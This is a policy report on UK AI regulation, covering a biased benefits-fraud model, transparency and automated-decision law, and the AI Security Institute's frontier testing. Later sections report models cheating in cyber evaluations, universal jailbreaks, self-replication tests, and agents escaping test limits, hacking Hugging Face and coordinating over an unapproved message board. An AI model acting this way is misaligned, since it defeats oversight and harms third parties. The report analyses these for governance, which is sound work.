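The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most British benefits, uses machine learning to select claims for staff to check for fraud. One model examines requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. In 2024 the legal charity Public Law Project obtained the department's internal fairness analysis under freedom-of-information law. The analysis found statistically significant disparities in the model's selections by age, disability, marital status and nationality. It did not test for race. The department said it had no immediate concerns about discrimination, because a member of staff always made the final decision.

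Such disparities can arise without anyone intending them. Suppose two groups of claimants both commit fraud in 2 per cent of cases, but staff have investigated half of the first group and only a tenth of the second. The records will show fraud in 1 per cent of the first group's claims and 0.2 per cent of the second's. If the developers treat every claim without a recorded fraud as honest, the model will rate the first group as five times as risky. Staff will then investigate that group more, and the new records will appear to confirm the model's predictions. The department could break this cycle by also investigating a random sample of claims.

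Fraud flags are also wrong far more often than live face matches. Official figures obtained by Big Brother Watch in 2024 showed that about two-thirds of the housing benefit claims flagged as high-risk over three years were legitimate. More than 200,000 people were investigated for no good reason. A check may only require sending in documents, but some claimants wait for money they need for rent or food, and a human decision at the end does not undo that delay.

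### The transparency standard

People can challenge a model only if they know it exists. In 2021, the government launched the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a form in which public bodies describe the algorithmic tools they use. A short first part explains in plain language what a tool does and why. The second part details the data, the model, the human role in decisions, and the risks. The government publishes the completed records online.

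Ministers made the standard mandatory for central government departments in February 2024. It applies to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact directly with the public. Departments were slow to comply. In March 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that only 33 records had appeared by January, although government had many more AI projects under way.

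The duty comes from government policy rather than an Act of Parliament, so no regulator can fine a department that ignores it. It does not bind police forces, although a few have published records voluntarily. Departments may also withhold details that would help people cheat. This exception is reasonable for fraud models, but it covers some of the tools that most need scrutiny. A record would help a claimant or charity ask the right questions, but claimants could not usually learn from it that a model had flagged them.

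### Decisions by software alone

Data protection law gives people more specific rights when software makes a decision by itself. Until recently, organisations could fully automate decisions with legal or similarly significant effects only if the person explicitly consented, a contract made it necessary or a law authorised it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed this rule. Since February 2026, organisations have been able to automate most such decisions for a wider range of lawful reasons, provided they tell the person about the decision, let them comment on and contest it, and give them access to a human who can intervene. The tighter restrictions remain mainly for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

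The change matters more to companies than to public bodies, which could often already rely on a law that authorised the decision. For both, much depends on whether a human was meaningfully involved.

| How the department uses the model | Did software alone decide? | What the claimant can demand |
|---|---|---|
| It refuses an advance payment automatically | Yes | An explanation, a chance to contest the refusal, and human intervention |
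| It flags the claim, and an official studies the evidence and refuses | No | Only the general protections of benefits, equality and data protection law |
| It recommends refusal, and an official approves hundreds of refusals an hour | Probably, because the official's role is not meaningful | The same as in the first row, if the claimant can prove how the official worked |

The third claimant needs protection most but will find it hardest to get, because the refusal letter will carry an official's name. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement, which could settle such cases or weaken the test. The police have similar rules with wider exceptions. For example, they may withhold the safeguards to protect an investigation if a human reconsiders the decision as soon as practicable.

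### The Joint Committee on Human Rights

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published by the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 14 September 2026, argues that problems like these require a general AI law. The report's examples include the profiling of prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, and software that flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause. The cross-party committee of MPs and peers received more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings with academics, campaigners, technology companies, regulators and the AI minister.

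Witnesses disagreed about what would help most. Privacy campaigners wanted new laws. Privacy International (2025) wrote that in more than 30 years it had never seen a technology "deployed in the UK with this level of abandon". Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that regulators stressed money and cooperation. It counts at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI and none dedicated to it.

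The committee's central argument is that the law should place responsibility on whoever is best able to prevent the harm. British law mostly applies when someone puts an AI system to use, so responsibility falls on the deployer. Developers know more about how a system works and where it fails, but large ones can use their contracts to pass liability to customers with less power and expertise.

In the Bridges case, the force had to answer for possible bias in software whose maker would not disclose its training data. Making deployers responsible can still work, however. Police forces later paid the National Physical Laboratory to test their software, and a force can refuse to buy a product that fails. But a small employer that buys recruitment software lacks the money for such tests and has little influence over the supplier.

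Lawyers disagree about how far existing law applies to developers. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, considers the law flexible enough to deal with harm from AI. A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* explains that the taskforce expects contracts to be the main way to allocate liability, with negligence law applying where there is no contract. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech old law part 2*, report that the final version of the taskforce's statement, published by August, kept its core conclusions. In principle, someone harmed by an AI system could therefore sue a developer. However, the committee worries about relying on contracts because a large developer usually writes the terms.

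The committee made 20 formal recommendations, which Rijo (2026) describes in detail in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. The main ones are these.

- Bans: Parliament should prohibit some uses outright, including subliminal techniques, software that infers emotions, and "inappropriate" profiling or use of biometric data. The ban would extend to developing very powerful systems that could escape human control. A public consultation would settle the exact list.
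- Prior approval: nobody could supply or use a system that posed a high risk to human rights until it had been approved.
- Due diligence: developers, suppliers and deployers would each have to look for and prevent unacceptable risks, with duties that matched their role and the seriousness of the risk.
- Transparency: organisations would have to say when they use AI systems that significantly affect people, and explain what for.
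- One regulator: an independent statutory body would receive complaints, set codes of practice and punish violations.

In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights adds that having a "human in the loop" should not by itself count as meaningful involvement. It also wants lighter duties for low-risk systems.

Prior approval would make the biggest difference to policing and benefits. An independent body could have asked for error rates by ethnic group before any force searched the Police National Database, and for a test by race before the DWP used its fraud model. Prior approval would also be the hardest proposal to carry out, because one regulator would have to understand every field. The phrase "inappropriate" use of biometric data is too vague for the police to know whether they could continue to scan crowds.

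### The government's answer

AI minister Kanishka Narayan put the government's case to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 25 February 2026, arguing that data protection, equality and human rights law already apply to AI (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). Bridges supports his argument, since one citizen used all three kinds of law to defeat a police force, and the Met then wrote much tighter rules. Existing law also applies to new products without Parliament having to define them first.

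The same case shows the weakness of relying on people to sue. The Court of Appeal ruled more than two years after South Wales Police first scanned Bridges, and he had a campaign group's support. People who do not know that a model flagged them cannot sue. The white paper's principles include contestability and redress, but claimants cannot enforce them in court. The equality duty, which the Bridges judgment explained clearly in 2020, also did not prevent police from searching with a biased tool years later.

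Ministers have largely conceded that the existing rules on police facial recognition are inadequate. In November the Home Office described them as "a vast patchwork system" and said clear and consistent laws were needed. It has not explained why benefits and recruitment should be treated differently, when people in those areas are even less likely to know that software has assessed them.

The government's formal response to the committee was due by 14 November. On 1 December, the campaign group Open Rights Group posted its *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), which complained that ministers had not issued the response.

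## Frontier model testing by the AI Security Institute

Hospitals, police forces and most other deployers encounter a general-purpose model only after its developer has released it. AISI tries to examine such models earlier, and is best known for pre-deployment evaluation, the testing of a model's dangerous abilities and safeguards before its release. AISI is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has none of the powers of a regulator such as HSE, and cannot fine a developer, license a model or delay a launch.

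AISI has expertise that few governments can match, with over 100 technical staff, including former senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. It grew out of a taskforce that started in 2023 with £100 million of public money. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of AISI as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world.

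### From safety to security

By February 2024, three months after its launch, AISI had taken on 23 more researchers and begun testing models before release. In April it published Inspect, free software for running AI tests, and agreed to test models jointly with its American counterpart. The two institutes released joint evaluations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the end of the year.

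In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). Days earlier the American vice-president, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Kyle's department said the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not focus on freedom of speech. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), by AISI's director at the time, said the institute's mission had "sharpened and accelerated".

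After its name changed, AISI continued its research on alignment and loss of control, and added projects on fraud and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Its tests of frontier models cover four main areas.

- Cyber: can the model find and exploit flaws in software, or break into a network?
- Chemistry and biology: does it give people expertise that would help them make a weapon?
- Loss of control: could it do what it would need to do to escape human control, such as copying itself to other computers or hiding its abilities from testers?
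- Safeguards: how much effort does it take to get round the measures that companies use to block misuse?

AISI also studies how models persuade people and how users come to depend on them emotionally. It does not list discrimination among the risks it tests for, so a police force or benefits office worried about bias has to find another way to check for it.

### How an evaluation works

Before an evaluation, the developer and AISI agree which version of the model AISI will have access to, for how long, and with which safeguards switched on. Some tests need a version with fewer safeguards than the public will get, because if the model refuses every request, testers learn little about what it could do for someone who got past the refusals. AISI has signed research agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration.

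The testers then choose tasks. The simplest are question sets that software can mark. Longer written tasks require something like a laboratory plan, and agent tasks put the model in a simulated environment where it has to use tools over many steps. For agent tasks, the testers write a scaffold, software around the model that lets it run programs and keep track of its work. They also limit how many tokens, or small units of text, the model can process.

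Both choices affect the result. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reports that two weeks of work on one model's scaffold raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. AISI found in 2026 that larger computing budgets also let models solve harder tasks. A low score may therefore mean only that the testers ran out of time or money. Scores can also be too high, because AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and cheating may raise a model's score above its actual skill level.

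Next, the testers need a human baseline. AISI gave its open-ended questions to people with doctorates or similar experience, who scored 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry. A model that scores 50 per cent in biology has therefore done better than these experts, though its score would look mediocre without the baseline. For cyber tasks, AISI estimates how much experience a person would need to complete them, from a technically trained novice to an expert with ten years in the field.

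Comparing a model with experts does not show whether it would help an amateur, so AISI also runs uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet. In one study, non-experts wrote plans for a virology experiment, and the odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high in the group with AI. The probability was less than 4.7 times as high. If 10 per cent of the internet group had written one, for example, the equivalent for the AI group would be about 34 per cent. A feasible plan is also well short of a successful experiment, though AISI found in other studies that novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

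In safeguard testing, specialists pose as attackers and look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. The most serious are universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request. The testers measure how long an expert takes to find one.

AISI reports its findings to the developer, which can fix weaknesses before launch, and to the parts of government that need to prepare for the model's abilities. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI's pre-deployment tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. The developer decides what to do about them. The tests have no pass mark, and a good result does not certify that the model is safe.

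AISI publishes its test results last, if at all. According to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had until then shared results mainly within government and with AI companies. It now publishes some results for named models, but keeps the details of its most dangerous tasks secret. This is sensible because those details could help an attacker, but it means outsiders cannot repeat the tests and have to trust AISI's account of them.

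### Two years of results

The Trends Report draws on tests of more than 30 systems. The table compares earlier models with the best ones AISI had tested by autumn 2025. The biology percentages are converted from AISI's published comparisons with experts.

| Task | Earlier models | Best models in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks at apprentice level | Just over 10% solved in early 2024 | 50% |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% |
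| Open-ended biology questions (experts scored 38%) | About 23% in 2022 | About 61% |
| Simplified parts of self-replication | Under 5% in early 2023 | Over 60% |

The self-replication tasks in the last row included obtaining computing power and passing the identity checks that financial services use. Models did well at these early stages but poorly at later ones, such as keeping a copy of themselves running. To replicate in the real world, a model would have to complete every stage in sequence without anyone noticing. AISI judged that the models of 2025 were unlikely to manage this, and it had not seen any try to replicate spontaneously.

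AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. Against one leading system, an expert needed 10 minutes and a publicly known method to get answers about biological misuse. Against another, released six months later, getting such answers took more than seven hours and a new method. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, called such progress "huge strides". That description fit that company, but AISI also found that basic attacks still worked on some recent systems. It found little relation between a model's capability and its resistance to attacks. Protection depended mostly on how much effort the developer had put into safeguards.

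These results cover models released up to October 2025, and the cyber figures went out of date fastest. AISI first saw a model complete an expert-level cyber task only in 2025.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. The first was a set of capture-the-flag exercises like those in the safety-case template. Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of the expert-level ones.

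Each exercise tests one skill, but a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore also tested models on The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a company's network for practice attacks. The full attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

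Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since three successes would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. For an attacker, though, the exact rate matters less than the chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes five independent attempts has a probability of 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent, of succeeding at least once.

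That calculation assumes that an attacker can fail without consequences. This was true on the range, which had no human defenders, lacked common security tools and imposed no penalty for setting off an alarm, but it would not be true on a guarded network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access, but that the test could not show whether it would get through good defences.

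Mythos Preview also failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial control systems. It got stuck in the section made up of ordinary office computers, so the result showed little about its skill with industrial equipment. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version, which AISI tested a month later, completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The April result could therefore have reassured a hospital or water company for only about a month.

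### How far behind open models are

A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor and ban users, and can withdraw the model. It loses those options if it publishes the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, because anyone can then copy the model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. These open-weight models are useful to researchers and to organisations that want to keep their data in-house, but their release is irreversible.

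AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones on cyber tasks by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for the open models of January to September 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, on which the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The 7-month figure comes from The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it.

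The open models were also cheaper to run. A full run on the range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Safeguards had very little effect on the tests.

The gap is an estimate based on limited data. Only 8 of the 70 tasks were at expert level, and AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. AISI also warned that the trend did not predict whether open models would soon match Mythos Preview's leap. If the same gap applied, open models would match it between August and November 2026.

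The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American test of a Chinese open-weight model. In the test, Kimi K3 outperformed earlier open-weight models but remained far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws. It also helped with attacks without resistance.

One possible remedy is to remove dangerous material from the training data. AISI tested this on open models of proteins in October and found it effective and selective, although further training might undo it. For now, AISI advises defenders to install security updates, restrict access and keep proper logs before the same abilities become available without safeguards.

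### An incident during testing

In July 2026 AISI's own testing caused a serious incident. Testers had given models internet access during a cyber exercise to imitate an attacker's tools. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that in 9 of 43 runs the company's model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

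AISI published a report in August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that by 1 October AISI had restricted internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests, and that it resumed most of the work. The disclosure was prompt, and both AISI and Anthropic then investigated why the model behaved as it did. But AISI decided for itself when testing was safe enough to resume, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency, whereas an offshore operator would have had to satisfy HSE after a serious accident.

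Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use. However, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) advises evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model reasons that its surroundings are simulated.

### The Alignment Project

Testing can show that a model breaks the limits set for it, but not how to build one that stays within them. AISI funds research on that problem through the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026, AISI had chosen a first group of 60 projects, and new partners had brought total funding to £27 million. That would average £450,000 per project if the first group received all of it.

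The project aims to find ways to train, check and control AI that will still work on systems more capable than today's. It also aims to bring in mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists who would not otherwise work on AI. Public money is useful here because a company may neglect research that helps its competitors as much as itself.

The sum is small beside what the leading companies spend on making models more capable. Some of the partners are AI companies whose models AISI tests. Their support gives researchers money and computing power that the government might not provide, but it makes the institute more reliant on the companies it tests. Developers are also free to ignore any method the project produces.

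### The hearing of July 2026

On 8 July 2026, MPs questioned this reliance when the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, appeared before the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. In the transcript, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), Liberal Democrat MP Charlie Maynard asked him whether it was satisfactory that AISI could not force companies to hand over models before release.

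Narayan replied that getting access to models mattered more than whether a law required it. To his knowledge, no country outside the United States had used a statute to obtain models before release. Britain was the only country outside the United States with early access to the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He attributed this to "state capacity", meaning the skills AISI had built up that the companies found useful. He did not rule out a law, but wanted ministers to judge any change by whether it would preserve Britain's existing access.

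Maynard then questioned the quality of the tests. He said that AISI could not verify how well the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked, and that it had produced only interim results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing window was short. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models and offered to send the committee more detail.

AISI's own research gives some support to Maynard's complaint. If two weeks of work on a scaffold can raise a score by nearly 10 percentage points, a team with only a few days is likely to underestimate what a model can do. A developer can also change its safeguards after testing, and the published result then describes a version that nobody is using. Narayan could fairly reply that an incomplete test still gives the government more information than no test, but neither he nor AISI can require a company to allow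 more time.

Maynard ended by saying that Britain could not stop a model's release even if the results were alarming. He quoted a government report, *AI Scenarios 2030*, which warned of "potentially even existential harms" without government intervention. Narayan said that scenario was unlikely but that he took it very seriously. He conceded that Britain could not stop the models, or capable Chinese ones. He thought the country had to prepare its infrastructure for dangerous models because it could not expect to contain them.

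The spread of open models supports Narayan's view on containment. If they trail closed models by 4 to 7 months, blocking one closed model would not keep its abilities away from attackers for long. But defenders can use those months to repair their systems, and a power to delay a release would be one way to give them more time. That power would work poorly if the developer launched the model in other countries first.

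The disagreement about statute is over whether a legal power would strengthen AISI's access or put it at risk. Narayan's two facts do not settle this. They show that Britain obtained access without a law, but if no other country has tried to obtain it by law, nobody knows whether companies would comply with such a law or keep their models out of the country. He also argued that any British law would have less force because none of the companies was incorporated in Britain or trained its models there. This argument was less convincing for Google DeepMind, which is American-owned but has its headquarters in London.

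A regulator can have both expertise and legal power. HSE's inspectors have both, and oil platform operators cannot stop cooperating with them when it becomes inconvenient. Narayan himself called Britain's ability to see the models "very tenuous". Earlier in the same hearing, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, had said that the United States had delayed British access to some advanced models in recent weeks.

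### Seventeen days in the autumn

The next interruption, in early September, was public. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Anthropic said in its announcement that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

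On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, says it concerned the three models launched on 22 September.

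A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. The official explained that "they're American companies" and said the policy applied to every new frontier model. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that the White House was weighing the cybersecurity risks of more capable models after a series of incidents. Wanting to go first is reasonable for a government that fears attacks on its networks, but AISI could still have tested the models before launch if American agencies had finished early enough.

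AISI had lost the chance to warn a developer before a model's public release, but its other work continued. On 28 September it published simulations in which another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, attempted unauthorised attacks more often than its predecessors.

The White House reversed course in October. On 11 October, 17 days after the request became public, The Telegraph reported that American companies could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), another Reuters report. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the reversal a big win for Britain and noted that ministers were preparing to press for tougher AI security and international regulation.

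The episode shows a gap in Narayan's argument. AISI's expertise did not change between 24 September and 11 October, and the companies had worked with the institute willingly for years. Access stopped and restarted because of decisions in Washington. Technical skill makes companies want to cooperate, but it does not secure access when their own government asks them to withhold it.

In the government's favour, access returned quickly without a statute, and a British law might not have prevented the interruption. Under such a law, OpenAI and Anthropic would have faced a British legal duty that conflicted with an American request, and they could have avoided the duty by selling the model later in Britain or not at all. Ministers and MPs would have to address this difficulty in any proposal for statutory powers.

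The 17-day interruption in access was long enough to matter. Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models were already on sale when Politico published its report, so restoring access could not make up for the missed pre-release tests. Because developers launch new models every few weeks, even a brief interruption can leave AISI behind on a whole round of releases.

### A wider role in assurance

AISI would be less exposed to such decisions if less of its work depended on early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to support the British assurance industry, the firms that measure and check what AI systems can do. These firms already add more than £1 billion a year to the economy, and the government estimates that the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right help.

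Cavanaugh and Camilleri's plan begins with Inspect, which several national institutes and independent evaluators already use. If it became the standard tool, new firms would not have to build their own, and buyers could compare results more easily. AISI would also help set requirements for firms that test AI for public bodies and essential services. The UK Accreditation Service, which checks the competence of testing laboratories in many industries, could then certify the firms that met them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also suggest that AISI research neglected problems, such as how to identify AI agents and trace their actions.

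In October 2026, AISI set out the technical practices it thinks frontier developers most urgently need and promised to work with industry on them.

A larger AI assurance industry would help organisations that deploy AI more directly than AISI's current tests do. For example, an NHS trust needs to know whether an AI note-taker leaves out patients' allergies. A certified firm could test that in the trust's own clinics, whereas the underlying model's score on a simulated network attack is of little use to the trust.

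Cavanaugh and Camilleri themselves warn that the plan could overstretch AISI's technical staff, and ministers would first have to widen AISI's remit beyond security research. Certification would show only that a tester was competent. A hospital could still ignore the results, and a developer could refuse to let the assurance firm examine the underlying model, as it can with AISI.

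## Proposals for a frontier AI law and an international agreement

In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. According to *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a House of Commons letter to AI minister Kanishka Narayan, these agents had communicated through an unapproved message board. The incident was separate from the one in AISI's own tests that month.

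British rules on AI mostly cover deployers, but in this incident a developer was running a test, and the victim was another company. In her letter of 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan four questions about the incident.

- What did it mean for the UK's AI safety framework?
- What reporting requirements applied to such incidents, and were they adequate?
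- What had ministers discussed with developers about containing AI systems, and how confident were they in the developers' tests before release?
- Were voluntary commitments still enough, or was the government considering new legal requirements?

Existing law does little to make AI companies report hacking by their agents. An organisation that loses British people's personal data in a hack generally has to tell the ICO within 72 hours, but the company whose AI agents did the hacking has no equivalent duty. Criminal law also fits such cases badly. The basic hacking offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person who intends to get into a computer and knows they have no permission, so if agents break in and no member of staff intended it, prosecutors may have nobody to charge.

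In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement of 12 October, Narayan (2026) conceded that Britain could not "rely solely on the companies" to manage the risks. He said officials were planning how government should respond when agents cause serious harm, and were considering how organisations could report near misses. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published the same day, he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He also told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", though present law does not require them to follow that advice.

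### The committee's ten gaps

On 14 October the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee announced a long-term inquiry into AI safety. The committee had already heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who left over safety concerns, and had put their evidence to current representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Its first report, *Guardrails for growth*, followed on 18 November.

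The committee argues that a safety law would help the economy because people and businesses will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it. It cites estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth, worth up to £38 billion a year in extra output. The argument is weak for everyday tools, since millions of people started using chatbots without such a law. It is more convincing for hospitals and water companies, which are accountable for what their systems do.

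The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework. Each points to a remedy.

1. Risk thresholds: Britain has not defined which harms from frontier AI are unacceptable or how much risk is too much. Ministers would set the limits and answer to Parliament for them.
2. Model access: AISI depends on developers' consent. A statutory power would let it require access to a model before release.
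3. Independent verification: developers largely vouch for their own safety claims. Somebody outside the company would check them.
4. Internal deployment: developers train new models and put them to work inside the company before outsiders see them. Enforceable controls would cover training, internal use and containment.
5. Pre-release evidence: a developer can launch a model without showing anyone that it is safe. It would have to produce the evidence first, perhaps as a safety case.
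6. Incident reporting: developers would have to report serious incidents, which they can now keep to themselves.
7. Power to halt: ministers or a regulator would be able to restrict or stop the deployment of a dangerous model.
8. Irreversible release: developers would have to meet stricter conditions before publishing a model's weights.
9. Liability: people harmed by a model would have a clearer route to compensation.
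10. Whistleblowers: employees who report dangers would get stronger protection.

The first gap affects most of the others, because a regulator needs to know what counts as too dangerous before it can judge evidence or halt a release. Nobody can yet calculate a yearly risk of death for a frontier model, so a workable threshold would probably be based on an ability or an event instead. For example, a developer might have to stop and notify the authorities if a model can complete a full attack on a company network, or if an agent escapes its test environment.

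Closing the fourth gap would depart furthest from how Britain regulates AI now. In other industries the state regulates dangerous work as well as dangerous products. HSE can inspect a chemical works before it has sold anything, because an explosion there could kill people nearby. British AI policy has so far concentrated on products and their uses, but a frontier model can now do harm before its developer releases it.

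On the seventh gap, Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* that peers in the House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. The other half the headline refers to is British firms' reliance on foreign technology. Shutting down a model that hospitals and banks depend on could itself disrupt essential services, so these powers would need to come with a plan for what those organisations use instead.

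### What each power would have changed in July

The ten remedies would have differed greatly in how much they helped prevent the Hugging Face hack or limit its effects. The last column matters because OpenAI is an American company and is assumed here to have run the test outside Britain.

| Proposed power | Likely effect on the July incident | Could Britain enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | OpenAI would have known in advance which behaviour obliged it to stop the test | Only as a condition of doing business in Britain |
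| Model access | AISI could have studied the agents earlier, but might not have seen them work together | Partly, by refusing to let an untested model be sold |
| Independent verification | An outside expert might have noticed the weakness in the test's limits | Partly, if Britain accepted reports from approved foreign auditors |
| Controls on internal deployment | The best chance of prevention, since they would cover the test itself | With difficulty, because inspectors have no right to enter foreign premises |
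| Pre-release evidence | None during the test; OpenAI would later have had to explain the incident before a launch | Yes, at the point of sale |
| Incident reporting | No prevention, but a faster warning to other developers and possible targets | Yes for companies that sell here, though a missing report is hard to detect |
| Power to halt | None unless officials knew in time; afterwards they could have suspended related services | Only for services in Britain |
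| Safeguards for irreversible release | None, unless OpenAI had planned to publish the weights | Hardly at all once the files are online |
| Liability | A stronger financial reason to contain the agents, and an easier claim for any victim | Mainly for damage in Britain |
| Whistleblower protection | An employee with doubts about the test might have spoken up | Yes for staff who work in Britain |

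Controls on internal deployment had the best chance of preventing the hack, but they are among the hardest for Britain to impose on a foreign company. Incident reporting is much easier to impose but would not have prevented the hack.

Reporting an escape could still prevent repeats. As an invented example, suppose four other developers run similar tests, and each has a 10 per cent chance a month of a similar escape. The chance of at least one escape within three months is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72 per cent. If a prompt report helped them halve their monthly risk, the figure would fall to about 46 per cent. This benefit depends on the report arriving quickly and containing enough detail for others to act on. Those details might also help an attacker, so the body that receives reports would have to control who sees them.

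### Five approaches together

The committee thinks no single kind of law would be enough. It suggests that five may be needed together: targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for people who misuse models, and an international convention.

Each proposal would cover cases that another misses. Targeted rules can be precise, but Parliament can write them only for dangers it has already recognised. A general duty covers unforeseen dangers. Criminal penalties may deter a person who asks a model for help with an attack, but they would not have deterred the July attack if no human wanted it. Digital rights help an individual get a remedy, and overlap with the general AI law that the Joint Committee on Human Rights has proposed. A convention could reach companies that British inspectors cannot.

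The duty to prevent harm most resembles the employer's duty under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act, which works partly because HSE can usually point to recognised good practice. Frontier developers have little agreed practice to follow, so they would not know what a bare duty required until a court or regulator interpreted it. The technical practices that AISI published in October could serve as a first version of agreed practice. Parliament would also have to decide whether the duty requires everything reasonably practicable or something stricter, given how large the worst harms could be.

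### AISI's letter to the prime minister

A duty to prevent harm assumes that developers know how to prevent it. On 29 November, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about how far that is true. Burnham had the letter published the next day. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) states that there are "no known methods" that ensure a model will consistently act as its developers intend. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a second claim, that "no reliable evidence" suggests current techniques can keep more capable systems safe.

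The first claim describes the alignment problem, which is that developers cannot guarantee a model will behave as intended, even if it does so almost all the time. Engineers in other fields cannot guarantee perfect behaviour either, but they can usually estimate how often a valve will stick and add a backup. The second claim is therefore more worrying. If results from today's models are a poor guide to future ones, a developer cannot simply rely on its existing safety record to estimate how often a new model will fail.

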